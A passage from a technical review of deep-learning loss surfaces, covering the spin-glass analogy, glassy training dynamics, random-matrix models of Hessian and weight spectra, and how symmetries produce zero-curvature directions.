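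$$L(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H}, \qquad \frac1\Lambda\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda} w_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $X$'s are independent standard normal numbers. This is the $H$-spin spherical spin glass, in which every group of $H$ spins has its own random interaction.

### Where the critical points lie

At a typical point on the sphere, $L/\Lambda$ is close to zero. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, worked out how many critical points of each index lie below any given level $u\Lambda$ when $\Lambda$ is large. They use the fact that the Hessian at a critical point with loss $u\Lambda$ is a random symmetric matrix plus a multiple of the identity. In the scaling used here, the eigenvalues of the random part fill the interval between $-2\sqrt{H(H-1)}$ and $2\sqrt{H(H-1)}$, and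 the second part shifts them all by $-Hu$. The lower the loss, the further the eigenvalues move up. The whole interval is positive once $u$ is below $-E_\infty$, where

$$E_\infty = 2\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{H}}.$$

For $H=3$ the threshold is at $-1.633$. A critical point halfway between zero and the threshold has about 20% negative eigenvalues, so with $\Lambda = 1{,}000$ the loss curves downward in nearly 200 directions.

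The mean number of critical points with index $k$ below the level $u\Lambda$ grows like $e^{\Lambda\Theta_k(u)}$. For $u\le -E_\infty$,

$$\Theta_k(u) = \tfrac12\ln(H-1) - \frac{H-2}{4(H-1)}\,u^2 - (k+1)\,I(u),$$

$$I(u) = -\frac{u}{E_\infty^2}\sqrt{u^2-E_\infty^2} - \ln\!\Big(-u+\sqrt{u^2-E_\infty^2}\Big) + \ln E_\infty.$$

Above the threshold, $\Theta_k$ stays constant, which means that almost no further critical points of index $k$ appear there. As $u$ decreases below the threshold, $I(u)$ grows, and each additional negative direction adds another $I(u)$. Saddles of higher index therefore run out sooner. Critical points of index $k$ or higher become improbable below the level $-E_k\Lambda$ at which $\Theta_k$ reaches zero, and $-E_0\Lambda$ is a lower bound for the ground state, the lowest value of all. For $H=3$, the formula gives these layers:

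| $L/\Lambda$ | Critical points present |
|---|---|
| below −1.657 | none |
| −1.657 to −1.653 | minima |
| −1.653 to −1.650 | minima and saddles of index 1 |
| −1.650 to −1.633 | minima and saddles of index 1 and 2, with higher indices appearing one by one |
| above −1.633 | saddles whose index grows with $\Lambda$ |

With $\Lambda = 1{,}000$, and ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, the formulas give about $10^{150}$ critical points, of which only about half a million are minima. A descent that reaches the threshold achieves 98.5% of the greatest possible reduction in loss.

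The band is wider in deeper models. For $H=10$, the threshold is at $-1.897$ and the ground state at about $-2.135$, so a minimum at the threshold falls 11% short of the ground state. The claim that all minima are nearly as good as the best one is strongest for three layers, the case papers usually plot.

Auffinger and colleagues controlled only the mean number of critical points, which a few exceptional surfaces could dominate. Later work has largely removed this doubt. *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model* (2020) shows that the typical number of saddles of a given index grows at the same rate as the mean, wherever both are exponentially large. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026) gives a theorem on typical counts inside the band for every $H\ge3$. The mathematics of the spin glass is therefore well established, and the weak step in the argument is deriving the spin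 glass from a network.

### Experiments on small networks

*Explorations on high dimensional landscapes* (Sagun, Güney and colleagues, 2014) reports 5,000 gradient descent runs on three-spin glasses of each size. Runs on small systems got stuck at widely scattered energies, while those on large systems nearly always stopped in a narrow range just above the threshold, and almost none got closer to the ground state. Choromanska and colleagues conjecture that SGD on large networks likewise ends in the band of good minima.

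To test this, Choromanska and colleagues compared spin glasses of 25 to 500 dimensions with fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The networks had one hidden layer of 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units. They trained 1,000 networks of each size for 200 epochs, then rescaled the test losses so that different sizes had roughly the same average. In both systems, small models often ended with poor values, and the spread narrowed as size increased. For networks with 10 to 100 hidden units, they also computed the Hessian at the end of training. After they set eigenvalues of very small magnitude to zero, at most about 1% were negative, so the runs had ended at minima or at saddles of very low index.

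Training loss and test loss became less closely related as the networks grew:

| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Choromanska and colleagues take the weaker correlation between training and test loss in large networks as a sign that searching for the global minimum is of little use there. They may be right, but the correlation would also fall if all large networks reached nearly the same training loss. The remaining differences in test loss would then look mostly like noise, whether or not the global minimum would generalise well.

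The experiments also fit the theory less well than the similar plots suggest. They used networks with one hidden layer, which have two layers of weights, so $H=2$. Auffinger and colleagues call this case trivial, because the loss is then a quadratic form and its critical points are the $2\Lambda$ scaled unit eigenvectors of a matrix. Only two of these are minima, and both are global. The layered band does not exist for $H=2$, so it can't explain why the losses of these networks concentrate. The experiments also included no convolutional networks.

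Sagun and colleagues used deeper networks, with two hidden layers, in a teacher-student test on MNIST. Students with at least as many units as the teacher can copy it exactly, and every reordering of the units gives another perfect copy. SGD found none of them. The training loss levelled off at 0.0183 for the smallest student and 0.0168 for the largest, which the researchers interpret as a floor like that of the spin glass. But the students learned from the teacher's probabilities, and if their loss was ordinary cross-entropy, even a perfect copy would have a positive loss equal to the average entropy of those probabilities. That entropy could account for part or all of the floor. Sagun and colleagues write that differences in connectivity mean the two systems "are not mathematically analogous", and propose that both are examples of a more general phenomenon.

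### Attempts to relax the assumptions

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, who derived the spin-glass connection, call its assumptions "possibly unrealistic" in *Open Problem* (2015) and ask whether some of them can be dropped. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) partly answered this by proving that every local minimum of a deep nonlinear network's expected loss is global. The proof still relies on an independence assumption from the earlier work, and its conclusion is false in general because some small ReLU networks provably have spurious local minima.

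*The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) removes the restriction to ReLU. It uses a piecewise-linear approximation of the activation function and treats the choice of piece at each unit as random. The loss is then the same spin glass plus a fixed polynomial that depends on the activation function. The thresholds $E_k$ and the exponential growth rates do not change, but the bound on the index within each layer is looser by two. The activation function affects only the finer corrections to the total count. The paper also extends the argument to several outputs and, by a rougher approximation, to cross-entropy.

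Baskerville and colleagues point out that this result counts both for and against the analogy. It is reassuring that the connection does not depend on a peculiarity of ReLU. But the model's main predictions do not depend on the activation function at all, even though that choice can make a large difference to how well a network trains.

Baskerville and colleagues also tested the assumption about path activity, on a fully connected network and on a convolutional one with three convolutional layers. If units were active at random and independently, with the same probability, each would be active for nearly the same share of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and a probability of one half, the shares would differ by only about half a percentage point. For ReLU, the shares were tightly clustered only in an untrained fully connected network with random inputs. In every other case, including the convolutional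 network, they describe the variance as "undeniably large". The share of units active for each input varied much less. The assumption therefore fails for individual units even when it roughly describes the network as a whole.

Baskerville and colleagues defend such models on the grounds that physicists have often learned from unrealistic simplifications. They regard the spherical constraint as a harmless stand-in for weight decay. But they doubt that a count of critical points is relevant to algorithms that run for a realistic time, and they note that the Hessians of real networks have large outlier eigenvalues that the spin glass lacks.

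### Training compared with glassy dynamics

One can test the analogy without any of these assumptions by comparing how networks and spin glasses move. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, did this for the three-spin glass and four networks, including a small convolutional network with 10 and 20 filters and a ResNet18. They tracked the loss and the mean squared displacement of the $M$ weights,

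$$\Delta(t_w, t_w+t) = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(w_i(t_w)-w_i(t_w+t)\big)^2,$$

which measures how far the weights move in the $t$ steps after step $t_w$. In a glass that has suddenly cooled, this movement becomes slower the longer one waits before measuring, which physicists call ageing.

During training, the loss hardly changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and finally levelled off near zero. While the loss was falling, the networks aged as the spin glass does. The slowdown did not seem to come from climbing over barriers in either system. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of nearly flat directions, partly because it also occurred in a very wide network whose loss surface should have no barriers.

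The networks differed from the spin glass in the final stage. The spin glass stays near the threshold and keeps ageing, and would need an exponentially long time to reach lower energies, whereas the networks reached the lowest possible loss, stopped ageing and then drifted near the bottom of the surface, though the ResNet18 run was too short to show this stage fully. Their displacement curves also lacked the plateau that appears when a glass gets stuck in a local minimum. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut the hidden layer of the widest network from 10,000 units to 10 and trained it on CIFAR-10, it behaved much more like a glass, and its loss stayed well above zero. They conjecture that there are two phases, an easy one for overparameterised networks and a glassy one for networks that are too small.

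The derivation helps explain why the model does not capture the easy phase. The model's random interactions come from a single input. Averaging over $n$ independent inputs gives another random polynomial of the same kind, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The amount of data therefore changes the scale of the surface but not its shape, and nothing in the model corresponds to having enough weights to fit every example.

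In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) made a more detailed comparison using about 10,000 fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added thermal noise to gradient descent to vary the temperature. Networks with too few weights for the data, or with weight decay, aged at low temperatures, while overparameterised networks without weight decay never aged. No network showed caging, in which a glass is temporarily trapped before it moves on, or a relaxation time that diverged above zero temperature. Kerr Winter and Janssen conclude that the networks lack an unambiguous glass phase, and suggest that the networks' basins may be too extended and irregular to act as cages. The networks had at most 34,522 weights, so the results are limited evidence about large image classifiers.

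Training can succeed even when the loss surface has many bad minima. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024) discusses models in which gradient descent must recover a hidden signal from noisy data. Gradient descent can succeed in these models even when the surface has exponentially many spurious minima, so the number of minima is a poor guide to which of them, if any, it will reach.

### Why the model cannot recognise copies

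The spin glass has no counterpart to reordering filters. The symmetry disappears when the model gives each path its own input. With two active hidden units, the output changes from $x(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)$ to

$$X_1a_1b_1 + X_2a_2b_2.$$

Swapping the units leaves the first expression unchanged but turns the second into $X_1a_2b_2+X_2a_1b_1$. If $X_1=1$, $X_2=-1$, $a_1b_1=2$ and $a_2b_2=1$, the output changes from 1 to −1. The reduction to $\Lambda$ distinct weights then removes the hidden units.

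For even $H$, the only symmetry left is that reversing the signs of all the weights preserves the loss. For odd $H$, this reverses the sign of the loss, so no symmetry is left. An MNIST network with 25 hidden units has $25!\approx1.6\times10^{25}$ copies of any minimum at which all its units differ, not counting those produced by ReLU's rescalings. Its spin-glass counterpart has only two minima. The half a million minima of the three-spin model with $\Lambda=1{,}000$ are not copies of one solution, and their number is not a count of solutions with copies removed.

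The model also cannot be used to compare the functions that networks compute at two minima. It assigns a loss to each setting of the weights, but the data have already been absorbed into the random interactions, so it does not give the network's output for another image. When Choromanska and colleagues call most local minima of large networks equivalent, they mean that the minima have similar losses and perform similarly on test data. Their histograms would look the same whether all 1,000 networks of one size were reordered copies of each other or each had learned a different function.

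The barriers between minima also differ. In the spin glass, any path from the ground state to another minimum must climb by at least $\Lambda(E_0-E_1)$, or about $0.004\Lambda$ for $H=3$, and this barrier grows with the size of the system. Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. connected separately trained image networks by curves with almost no barrier.

### How researchers use spin glasses now

Recent work tends to treat the 2015 result as a source of intuition rather than a description of real networks. Huang and Deng write that its assumptions of independence and redundancy "remain unverified for practical architectures". They prefer to describe the loss surface as having wide, connected valleys. They cite a proof that the parameter settings with loss below any given level form a single connected set in sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear activations. In a spin glass,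 by contrast, high barriers separate the lowest minima.

Spin-glass methods are still used, but for other questions. Zecchina and Perrupato describe results for the binary perceptron, a single unit whose weights are all +1 or −1. When it has to memorise random labels, solutions exist for up to about 0.83 examples per weight. Nearly all of them are isolated and far apart, and finding a typical one would take exponentially long. Successful algorithms find rare regions where many solutions lie close together. These regions seem to break up at about 0.77 examples per weight, and researchers conjecture that learning then becomes hard even though solutions still exist.

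A two-layer model with fixed random features in the first layer behaves similarly. With enough extra weights, the dense regions join up and learning becomes easy, although nearly all solutions are still isolated and generalise poorly. In both models, counting all solutions does not predict which ones training finds. The same objection applies to predicting where SGD ends from the band of critical points, although these models have binary weights and are also far from image classifiers.

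*High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) applies spin-glass theory to a model's latent variables, the internal quantities that represent each input, and tests the theory's predictions on trained models. It explicitly does not treat the weights as spins or the training loss as their energy.

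## Random-matrix models of the curvature at a minimum

The Hessian in the spin-glass model is a random matrix only because of a long chain of assumptions. A more direct approach is to model a real network's Hessian as a matrix with random entries, then check whether the model's eigenvalues match the network's. Granziol recalls a precedent from physics in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020). Eugene Wigner replaced the intractable energy matrix of an atomic nucleus with a random symmetric matrix, and the gaps between its eigenvalues agreed very well with the measured gaps between energy levels.

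### Two laws for two kinds of randomness

Suppose we fill a symmetric $P\times P$ matrix with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/P$. For large $P$, the eigenvalues spread over the interval from $-2\sigma$ to $2\sigma$ with density

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\sqrt{4\sigma^2-\lambda^2}.$$

This is Wigner's semicircle law, which describes a symmetric matrix of pure noise. Half of the eigenvalues are negative. The entries need not be Gaussian, but if they are, the matrix belongs to the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE), the most studied case.

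The Marchenko-Pastur law describes sample covariances. Take $N$ random vectors, each with $P$ independent entries of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and average their outer products. If $X$ has these vectors as its columns, the result is $XX^\top/N$, and with $q=P/N$ its nonzero eigenvalues have the density

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi q\sigma^2\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2(1\pm\sqrt q)^2.$$

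No eigenvalue is negative. For $\sigma=1$ and $q=\tfrac14$, the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25. If $q$ is above 1, there are too few vectors to span the space, so a fraction $1-1/q$ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. For $q=4$, three quarters of them are zero and the rest lie between 1 and 9, leaving a gap between 0 and 1.

A network's Hessian $H$ is the sum of two parts, one resembling each kind of matrix. They are the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and a part weighted by the network's errors, which Granziol calls the residual matrix $R$. For the squared loss, $G$ is an average of outer products, like a sample covariance. $R$ is symmetric, can have eigenvalues of either sign, and vanishes when every error is zero. Granziol warns that with cross-entropy, 100% training accuracy is not enough to make $R$ vanish, because the loss stays positive unless the network is fully confident in the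 right classes.

### How many directions should curve downward

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, use this split to predict the index of a critical point from its loss. They model $G$ with the Marchenko-Pastur law and $R$ with the semicircle law, and treat the two as independent. The spectrum then depends only on the loss $\varepsilon$ and the ratio $\phi$ of parameters to data points.

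Independence means here that the eigenvectors of $R$ point in random directions relative to those of $G$. Let $g(z)$ be the average of $1/(z-\lambda)$ over all eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $H$. In units where the eigenvalues of $G$ average 1 and those of $R$ have variance $2\varepsilon$, the rule for adding such matrices is

$$z = \frac1g + \frac{1}{1-\phi g} + 2\varepsilon g,$$

where the second term comes from $G$ and the third from $R$. The edges of the spectrum are the values of $z$ at which $dz/dg=0$. The lower edge reaches zero at the critical loss

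$$\varepsilon_c = \frac{1}{16}\Big(1-20\phi-8\phi^2+(1+8\phi)^{3/2}\Big).$$

Below $\varepsilon_c$, the model has no negative eigenvalues, so every critical point is a minimum. With four data points per parameter, $\phi=\tfrac14$ and $\varepsilon_c\approx0.0435$.

At this loss, the smallest eigenvalue of $R$ is −0.59 and the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ is only 0.25. The matrix $G + R$ still has no negative eigenvalues because the most negative directions of $R$ almost never align with the flattest directions of $G$. If they did, negative eigenvalues would appear at a loss of about 0.008.

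Above the critical loss, the lower edge moves below zero by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon-\varepsilon_c$. Close to the edge, the density of eigenvalues grows like the square root of the distance from it. The fraction below zero is the integral of that square root, which gives a power of 3/2:

$$\text{index} \approx \alpha_0\left(\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_c}{\varepsilon_c}\right)^{3/2}.$$

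For $\phi=\tfrac14$, the constant $\alpha_0$ is about 0.075. About 0.24% of the eigenvalues are negative at a loss 10% above the critical value, and about 0.67% are negative at 20% above it.

Pennington and Bahri's simulations support the exponent for critical points of small index. They also found, but could not explain, that the loss at the minima was close to $\tfrac12(1-\phi)^2$ in a task where networks had to memorise data. A linear model with the same number of parameters, fitted to random labels of variance 1, would have a loss of $\tfrac12(1-\phi)$, so the nonlinear networks' loss seems to have an extra factor of $1-\phi$.

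The critical loss falls to zero at $\phi=1$. With more parameters than data points, $G$ has eigenvalues that are exactly zero, and in the model even a slight residual makes some eigenvalues of $H$ negative. Every critical point with positive loss would then be a saddle. This could explain why overparameterised networks reach zero loss, but it depends heavily on the assumption that $G$ and $R$ are independent.

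That assumption is doubtful because $G$ and $R$ come from the same network and the same data. At the saddle of the two-kernel edge detector, the swap symmetry forces them to have the same eigenvectors. The most negative direction of $R$ is also the flattest direction of $G$, an alignment that is practically impossible under the random model.

### Spectra of trained image classifiers

Granziol found that neither law fitted the spectra of trained convolutional networks. The main example was a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

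| Part of the Hessian | Assumed law | Predicted shape | Measured in the VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | Marchenko-Pastur | zeros, then a gap, then a broad bulk | most eigenvalues at or near zero, no gap, rapid decay, large outliers |
| Residual | semicircle | broad bulk with sharp cut-offs | sharp peak at zero, rapid decay, smaller outliers |

The missing gap is a serious discrepancy. The network has 15.3 million weights, but $G$ has rank at most 5 million because there are 50,000 images with 100 outputs each. The Marchenko-Pastur law with $q\approx3$ predicts that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about 7% of the largest in the bulk. In the trained network, the nonzero eigenvalues instead cluster near zero.

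The full Hessians of the VGG-16 (with batch normalisation) and of a 110-layer residual network differed from the semicircle in similar ways. Finite size is not a plausible explanation, because the typical deviation from the limiting shape shrinks roughly as $P^{-1/4}$, which is under 2% for a network this large.

These results count against Pennington and Bahri's formula for the critical loss, which uses the exact shapes of both laws. Their exponent of 3/2 is more robust, since any bulk whose square-root edge moves steadily through zero would give it. But a spectrum with a sharp peak at zero has no such edge, so even the exponent may not hold for large classifiers.

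Granziol extends the criticism to the layering of critical points in the spin glass. The proof that few high-index critical points lie at low loss relies on the extreme eigenvalues of a GOE matrix staying very close to the semicircle's edge, with extremely rare exceptions. Unequal variances among the matrix entries weaken this guarantee, and outliers like those in trained networks remove it.

Two other kinds of random matrix have spectra closer to the measured ones. The spectrum of a product of several random matrices has a peak at zero and a long tail, and Granziol reports that it fits the VGG-16's residual matrix excellently. However, the fitted formula is for a non-symmetric product with complex eigenvalues, and a Hessian's eigenvalues are real, so the fit describes the shape without explaining it. Sparse random matrices, in which most entries are zero, also have a spectral peak at zero.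 But only about 8% of the entries sampled from the VGG-16's Hessian were smaller than $10^{-8}$, so sparsity cannot be the whole explanation.

Granziol also suggests that the many near-zero eigenvalues explain why low-loss curves connect separate solutions. Such curves probably require near-zero eigenvalues, but a flat direction at one point does not show that a low-loss path leads to another minimum.

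More recent sources agree on the overall picture but describe the decay differently. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that the eigenvalues of a trained model decay exponentially. Huang and Deng write that trained networks have heavier-tailed bulks than the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts, and use the law only as a qualitative guide. The general model in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) does not specify the shape of the bulk, because measured bulks match no standard ensemble.

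### Why outliers are about as many as the classes

Random-matrix theory has a standard way to produce outliers. In the covariance example with $\sigma=1$, suppose the vectors have variance $1+\theta$ instead of 1 along a single direction. If $\theta$ is below $\sqrt q$, the extra variance disappears in the noise. Above that value, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and settles at

$$(1+\theta)\Big(1+\frac q\theta\Big).$$

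For $q=\tfrac14$ and $\theta=1$, this is 2.5, just outside the bulk's upper edge at 2.25.

Classes can supply these special directions. The gradients for two photographs of cats probably have more in common than those for a cat and a lorry. If $\mu_c$ is the mean gradient for class $c$ and all $k$ classes are equally common, then, ignoring the weighting that cross-entropy adds,

$$G = \frac1k\sum_{c=1}^k \mu_c\mu_c^\top + \text{(spread within classes)}.$$

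The sum over classes has rank at most $k$, so it can produce up to $k$ outliers, while the spread within classes produces the bulk.

According to Arjevani, Sagun and colleagues found about as many outliers as classes in 2017, in fully connected networks trained on MNIST and on mixtures of Gaussian clusters. Vardan Papyan then measured similar spectra in Gauss-Newton matrices and estimated the contributions of class means and spread directly from data. Papyan found that the residual matrix contributed no outliers, but Granziol found some in the VGG-16's residual matrix, on a smaller scale than those of $G$.

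Class means cannot be the only source of outliers, because Arjevani found outliers in three-layer ReLU networks trained on a regression task, which has no classes. The task had $d$ inputs and a single output, and the number of outliers grew in proportion to $d$. The bulk and outliers also appear in networks with only a few units, where results about infinitely large matrices explain little. The bulk near zero persists when there are many more examples than parameters, so a shortage of data cannot be its only cause. Arjevani's explanation is based on a nearby configuration with more symmetry and does not use random matrices.

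### Spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues

Wigner's random-matrix model successfully described the gaps between neighbouring energy levels in nuclei, but not the overall density of levels, which, like the density of Hessian eigenvalues, is not a semicircle. *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning* (Baskerville, Granziol and Keating, 2021) therefore examines the gaps between neighbouring Hessian eigenvalues.

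Eigenvalues of random symmetric matrices tend to keep apart. For the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\b&c\end{pmatrix}$, the gap is $\sqrt{(a-c)^2+4b^2}$, which is zero only if $a=c$ and $b=0$ at once. If $s$ is the gap divided by its average, the probability density for a $2\times2$ GOE matrix is

$$p(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4},$$

and this formula, known as the Wigner surmise, is very accurate for larger matrices too. Numbers scattered independently would follow $e^{-s}$ instead. A gap smaller than a tenth of the average has a probability of 0.8% under the Wigner surmise and 9.5% for independent numbers, so the two are easy to tell apart.

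The test needs exact eigenvalues, because the Lanczos method approximates their overall density but not the individual gaps between them. This limited Baskerville and colleagues to small models. Their convolutional network was a LeNet for CIFAR-10 with 6 and 16 filters, and they narrowed its fully connected layers to 35 and 50 units. These layer sizes give about 19,000 parameters, only 15% of them in the filters. The network reached 69% validation accuracy. They also tested fully connected networks on MNIST, a regression network on bicycle-hire data, and a single layer trained on the features of a ResNet-34.

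For the LeNet, they used the ratio of successive gaps,

$$r_i = \frac{\lambda_i-\lambda_{i-1}}{\lambda_{i-1}-\lambda_{i-2}},$$

which makes it unnecessary to estimate the average gap. The ratios agreed with the GOE prediction, even though the LeNet's overall density was clearly not a semicircle. The other models gave the same result, as did the Gauss-Newton matrix of the bicycle-hire network.

For some of the models, the agreement appeared only after Baskerville and colleagues removed eigenvalues smaller than $10^{-20}$ in size. The removed eigenvalues made up between 29% and 40% of the spectrum in one fully connected network on MNIST, though the layer trained on ResNet-34 features needed no cut-off. Many exact zeros violate the tendency of eigenvalues to repel each other. Continuous symmetries are one source of such zeros, so the cut-off removes some of the clearest signs of symmetry.

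### Why the spacings do not fix the shape

Gaps are smaller where eigenvalues are crowded, so one has to remove the effect of the overall density before comparing them. If $I(\lambda)$ is the average number of eigenvalues below $\lambda$, the standard method replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by $I(\lambda_i)$, which makes the average gap 1 everywhere. Taking ratios of successive gaps also largely removes the effect, because the density hardly changes across three neighbouring eigenvalues.

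The rescaled gaps contain no information about the density. For example, cubing every eigenvalue of a GOE matrix turns the semicircle into a spectrum with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, more like that of a trained network. But exactly as many eigenvalues lie below $\lambda^3$ in the new spectrum as lay below $\lambda$ in the old one, so the rescaled gaps are identical. Baskerville and colleagues showed something similar with random Hessians that had different densities, some with outliers or many zeros. The gap ratios of these Hessians were indistinguishable.

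The gaps between eigenvalues also don't determine whether a point is a minimum, because adding the same constant to every eigenvalue can turn a saddle into a minimum without changing any gap. So the GOE spacings are not evidence for Pennington and Bahri's critical loss or for the spin glass's bands, both of which depend on where the eigenvalues lie.

Two of the controls confirm this. Untrained networks had the same spacing statistics as trained ones, so the statistics do not reflect what a network has learned. The single-layer models also had these statistics, although their loss is convex and has no spurious minima. The spacings do support a weaker kind of model, which assumes GOE behaviour only between neighbouring eigenvalues. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* uses such a model and tests it indirectly by comparing its predictions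 with the largest outliers of Hessians computed on batches of data.

### Models that keep some of the network

Recent work tends to derive the Hessian's spectrum from a specific network instead of assuming one. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (Couto, Mourão and colleagues, 2025) studies a student whose weights already match the teacher's. All errors are then zero, so $R$ vanishes and the Hessian equals $G$.

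For a two-layer linear network with $N_i$ inputs, $N_h$ hidden units and one output, $y=W_2W_1x$, the nonzero eigenvalues for standard normal inputs are those of

$$W_1^\top W_1 + \|W_2\|^2 I.$$

With random teacher weights, the eigenvalues of the first term follow a scaled Marchenko-Pastur law, and the second term shifts them all by the same random amount, which is close to 1 in a wide network. For $N_i=100$ and $N_h=400$, there are 40,400 weights but only 100 nonzero eigenvalues, which lie between about 2 and 10. The Marchenko-Pastur law comes from the random weights here, whereas Pennington and Bahri obtain it from the data.

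The linear network has exact zeros but no crowd of small positive eigenvalues, unlike the nonlinear networks that Couto and colleagues computed numerically. This affects the last stage of training. If the weights start at random small distances from the optimum, the loss under gradient flow is proportional to

$$\int e^{-2\lambda t}\,\lambda\,\rho(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

If all nonzero eigenvalues are above 2, the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-4t}$. If instead the density near zero grows like $\lambda^{-a}$ with $a<1$, the loss falls only as $t^{-(2-a)}$. Couto and colleagues always found a Hessian of full rank with the error function as activation, so none of its near-zero eigenvalues were exactly zero. Their networks have no convolutions, and a student that matches its teacher exactly is a special kind of minimum.

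*Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives a gap between bulk and outlier eigenvalues in deep linear networks. For uncorrelated inputs and $L$ layers whose weight matrices have rank $r$ and nonzero singular values all equal to $m$, the Gauss-Newton matrix has $r^2$ eigenvalues at $L\,m^{2(L-1)}$ and a bulk at $m^{2(L-1)}$. Depth alone therefore separates the outliers from the bulk by a factor of $L$, even if the inputs have no cluster structure. However, a ten-class problem with rank 10 would have 100 outliers, whereas about 10 are usually observed.

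*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) derives from the data features of the Hessian's spectrum that earlier models had to assume. Its theorems cover clustered data and give the bulk and the outliers of each class's block of the Hessian at any point in training, not just at a minimum. Both depend only on a few summary statistics of the weights, much like the $Q$ and $R$ of the committee machine.

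*A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) calculates the spectrum at typical minima of a network whose hidden units read separate parts of the input. Such a network resembles a convolution with non-overlapping windows, except that each window has its own filter. The paper compares the theory with gradient descent on finite networks. With plentiful data, the simulations had a few eigenvalues below the bulk, on the opposite side from the class-related outliers. The comparison leaves these out, although isolated eigenvalues can strongly affect training.

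### Spectra of the weights themselves

The same laws also apply to the weights, which are much easier to analyse than a Hessian. Writing each filter as a row turns a convolutional layer into a matrix. PyTorch's example layer becomes a 33 × 144 matrix $W$ whose initial entries have variance 1/432. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ should initially lie between about 0.09 and 0.73. Eigenvalues that leave this range during training are evidence that the filters have acquired common structure.

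Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that in many large trained networks the whole spectrum of the weight matrices becomes heavy-tailed, with a tail that looks like a power law. They interpret this as a sign that training has built correlations into the weights at many scales. Mahoney's *Random matrix theory and modern machine learning* (2025) cites WeightWatcher, a diagnostic tool he developed with Martin, as one motivation for this line of work. Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow instead found that most singular values and singular vectors of trained weight matrices are statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and that only the largest seem to carry learned information. They also found that the tail is not, in general, a power law.

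Both descriptions may be right for different training settings. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) tracks a fully connected layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,000 outputs, trained with different batch sizes. With batches of 1,000, the spectrum stayed close to Marchenko-Pastur. As the batches got smaller, isolated large eigenvalues first appeared alongside a nearly unchanged bulk, as in Thamm and colleagues' account, and then the bulk itself became heavy-tailed, as in Martin and Mahoney's. With batches of 5, the matrix lost much of its rank and the network learned the task less well, so a heavier tail is not always a sign of better training.

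This evidence comes from a large fully connected layer, and filters are harder to study this way. The example layer has only 33 eigenvalues, too few to distinguish a power law from other long tails with any confidence.

Weight spectra are also of limited use for deciding whether two minima are copies. Reordering a layer's filters and its input channels does not change the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$, so two networks that differ only in filter order have identical spectra. However, networks with identical spectra are not necessarily copies, because rotating all the filters together also preserves the spectrum but generally changes what a ReLU network computes.

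## How much of the flatness comes from symmetry

Most Hessian eigenvalues of a trained network lie close to zero, and the standard random-matrix laws describe this cluster poorly. Symmetry is another possible explanation, because at a minimum the loss has no curvature along a direction in which the output never changes. But the exact symmetries of a ReLU network produce very few such directions, so recent work looks at approximate symmetries.

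### From a symmetry to a zero eigenvalue

A continuous symmetry is a family of weight changes $\phi(\alpha,\theta)$ that starts from $\phi(0,\theta)=\theta$ and satisfies $L(\phi(\alpha,\theta))=L(\theta)$ for every $\alpha$ and $\theta$. Let $v(\theta)$ be the direction in which the weights start to move, which is the derivative of $\phi$ with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha=0$. The loss does not change along this direction, so

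$$v(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(\theta) = 0.$$

This holds at every $\theta$, so both sides can be differentiated again, this time with respect to $\theta$:

$$Hv + \Big(\frac{\partial v}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla L = 0.$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $Hv=0$ and $v$ is an eigenvector of the Hessian $H$ with eigenvalue zero. In the toy model $y=w_1w_2x$, rescaling moves the weights along $v=(w_1,-w_2)$. At the minimum (2, ½), the Hessian has rows (¼, 1) and (1, 4), and multiplying it by (2, −½) gives zero.

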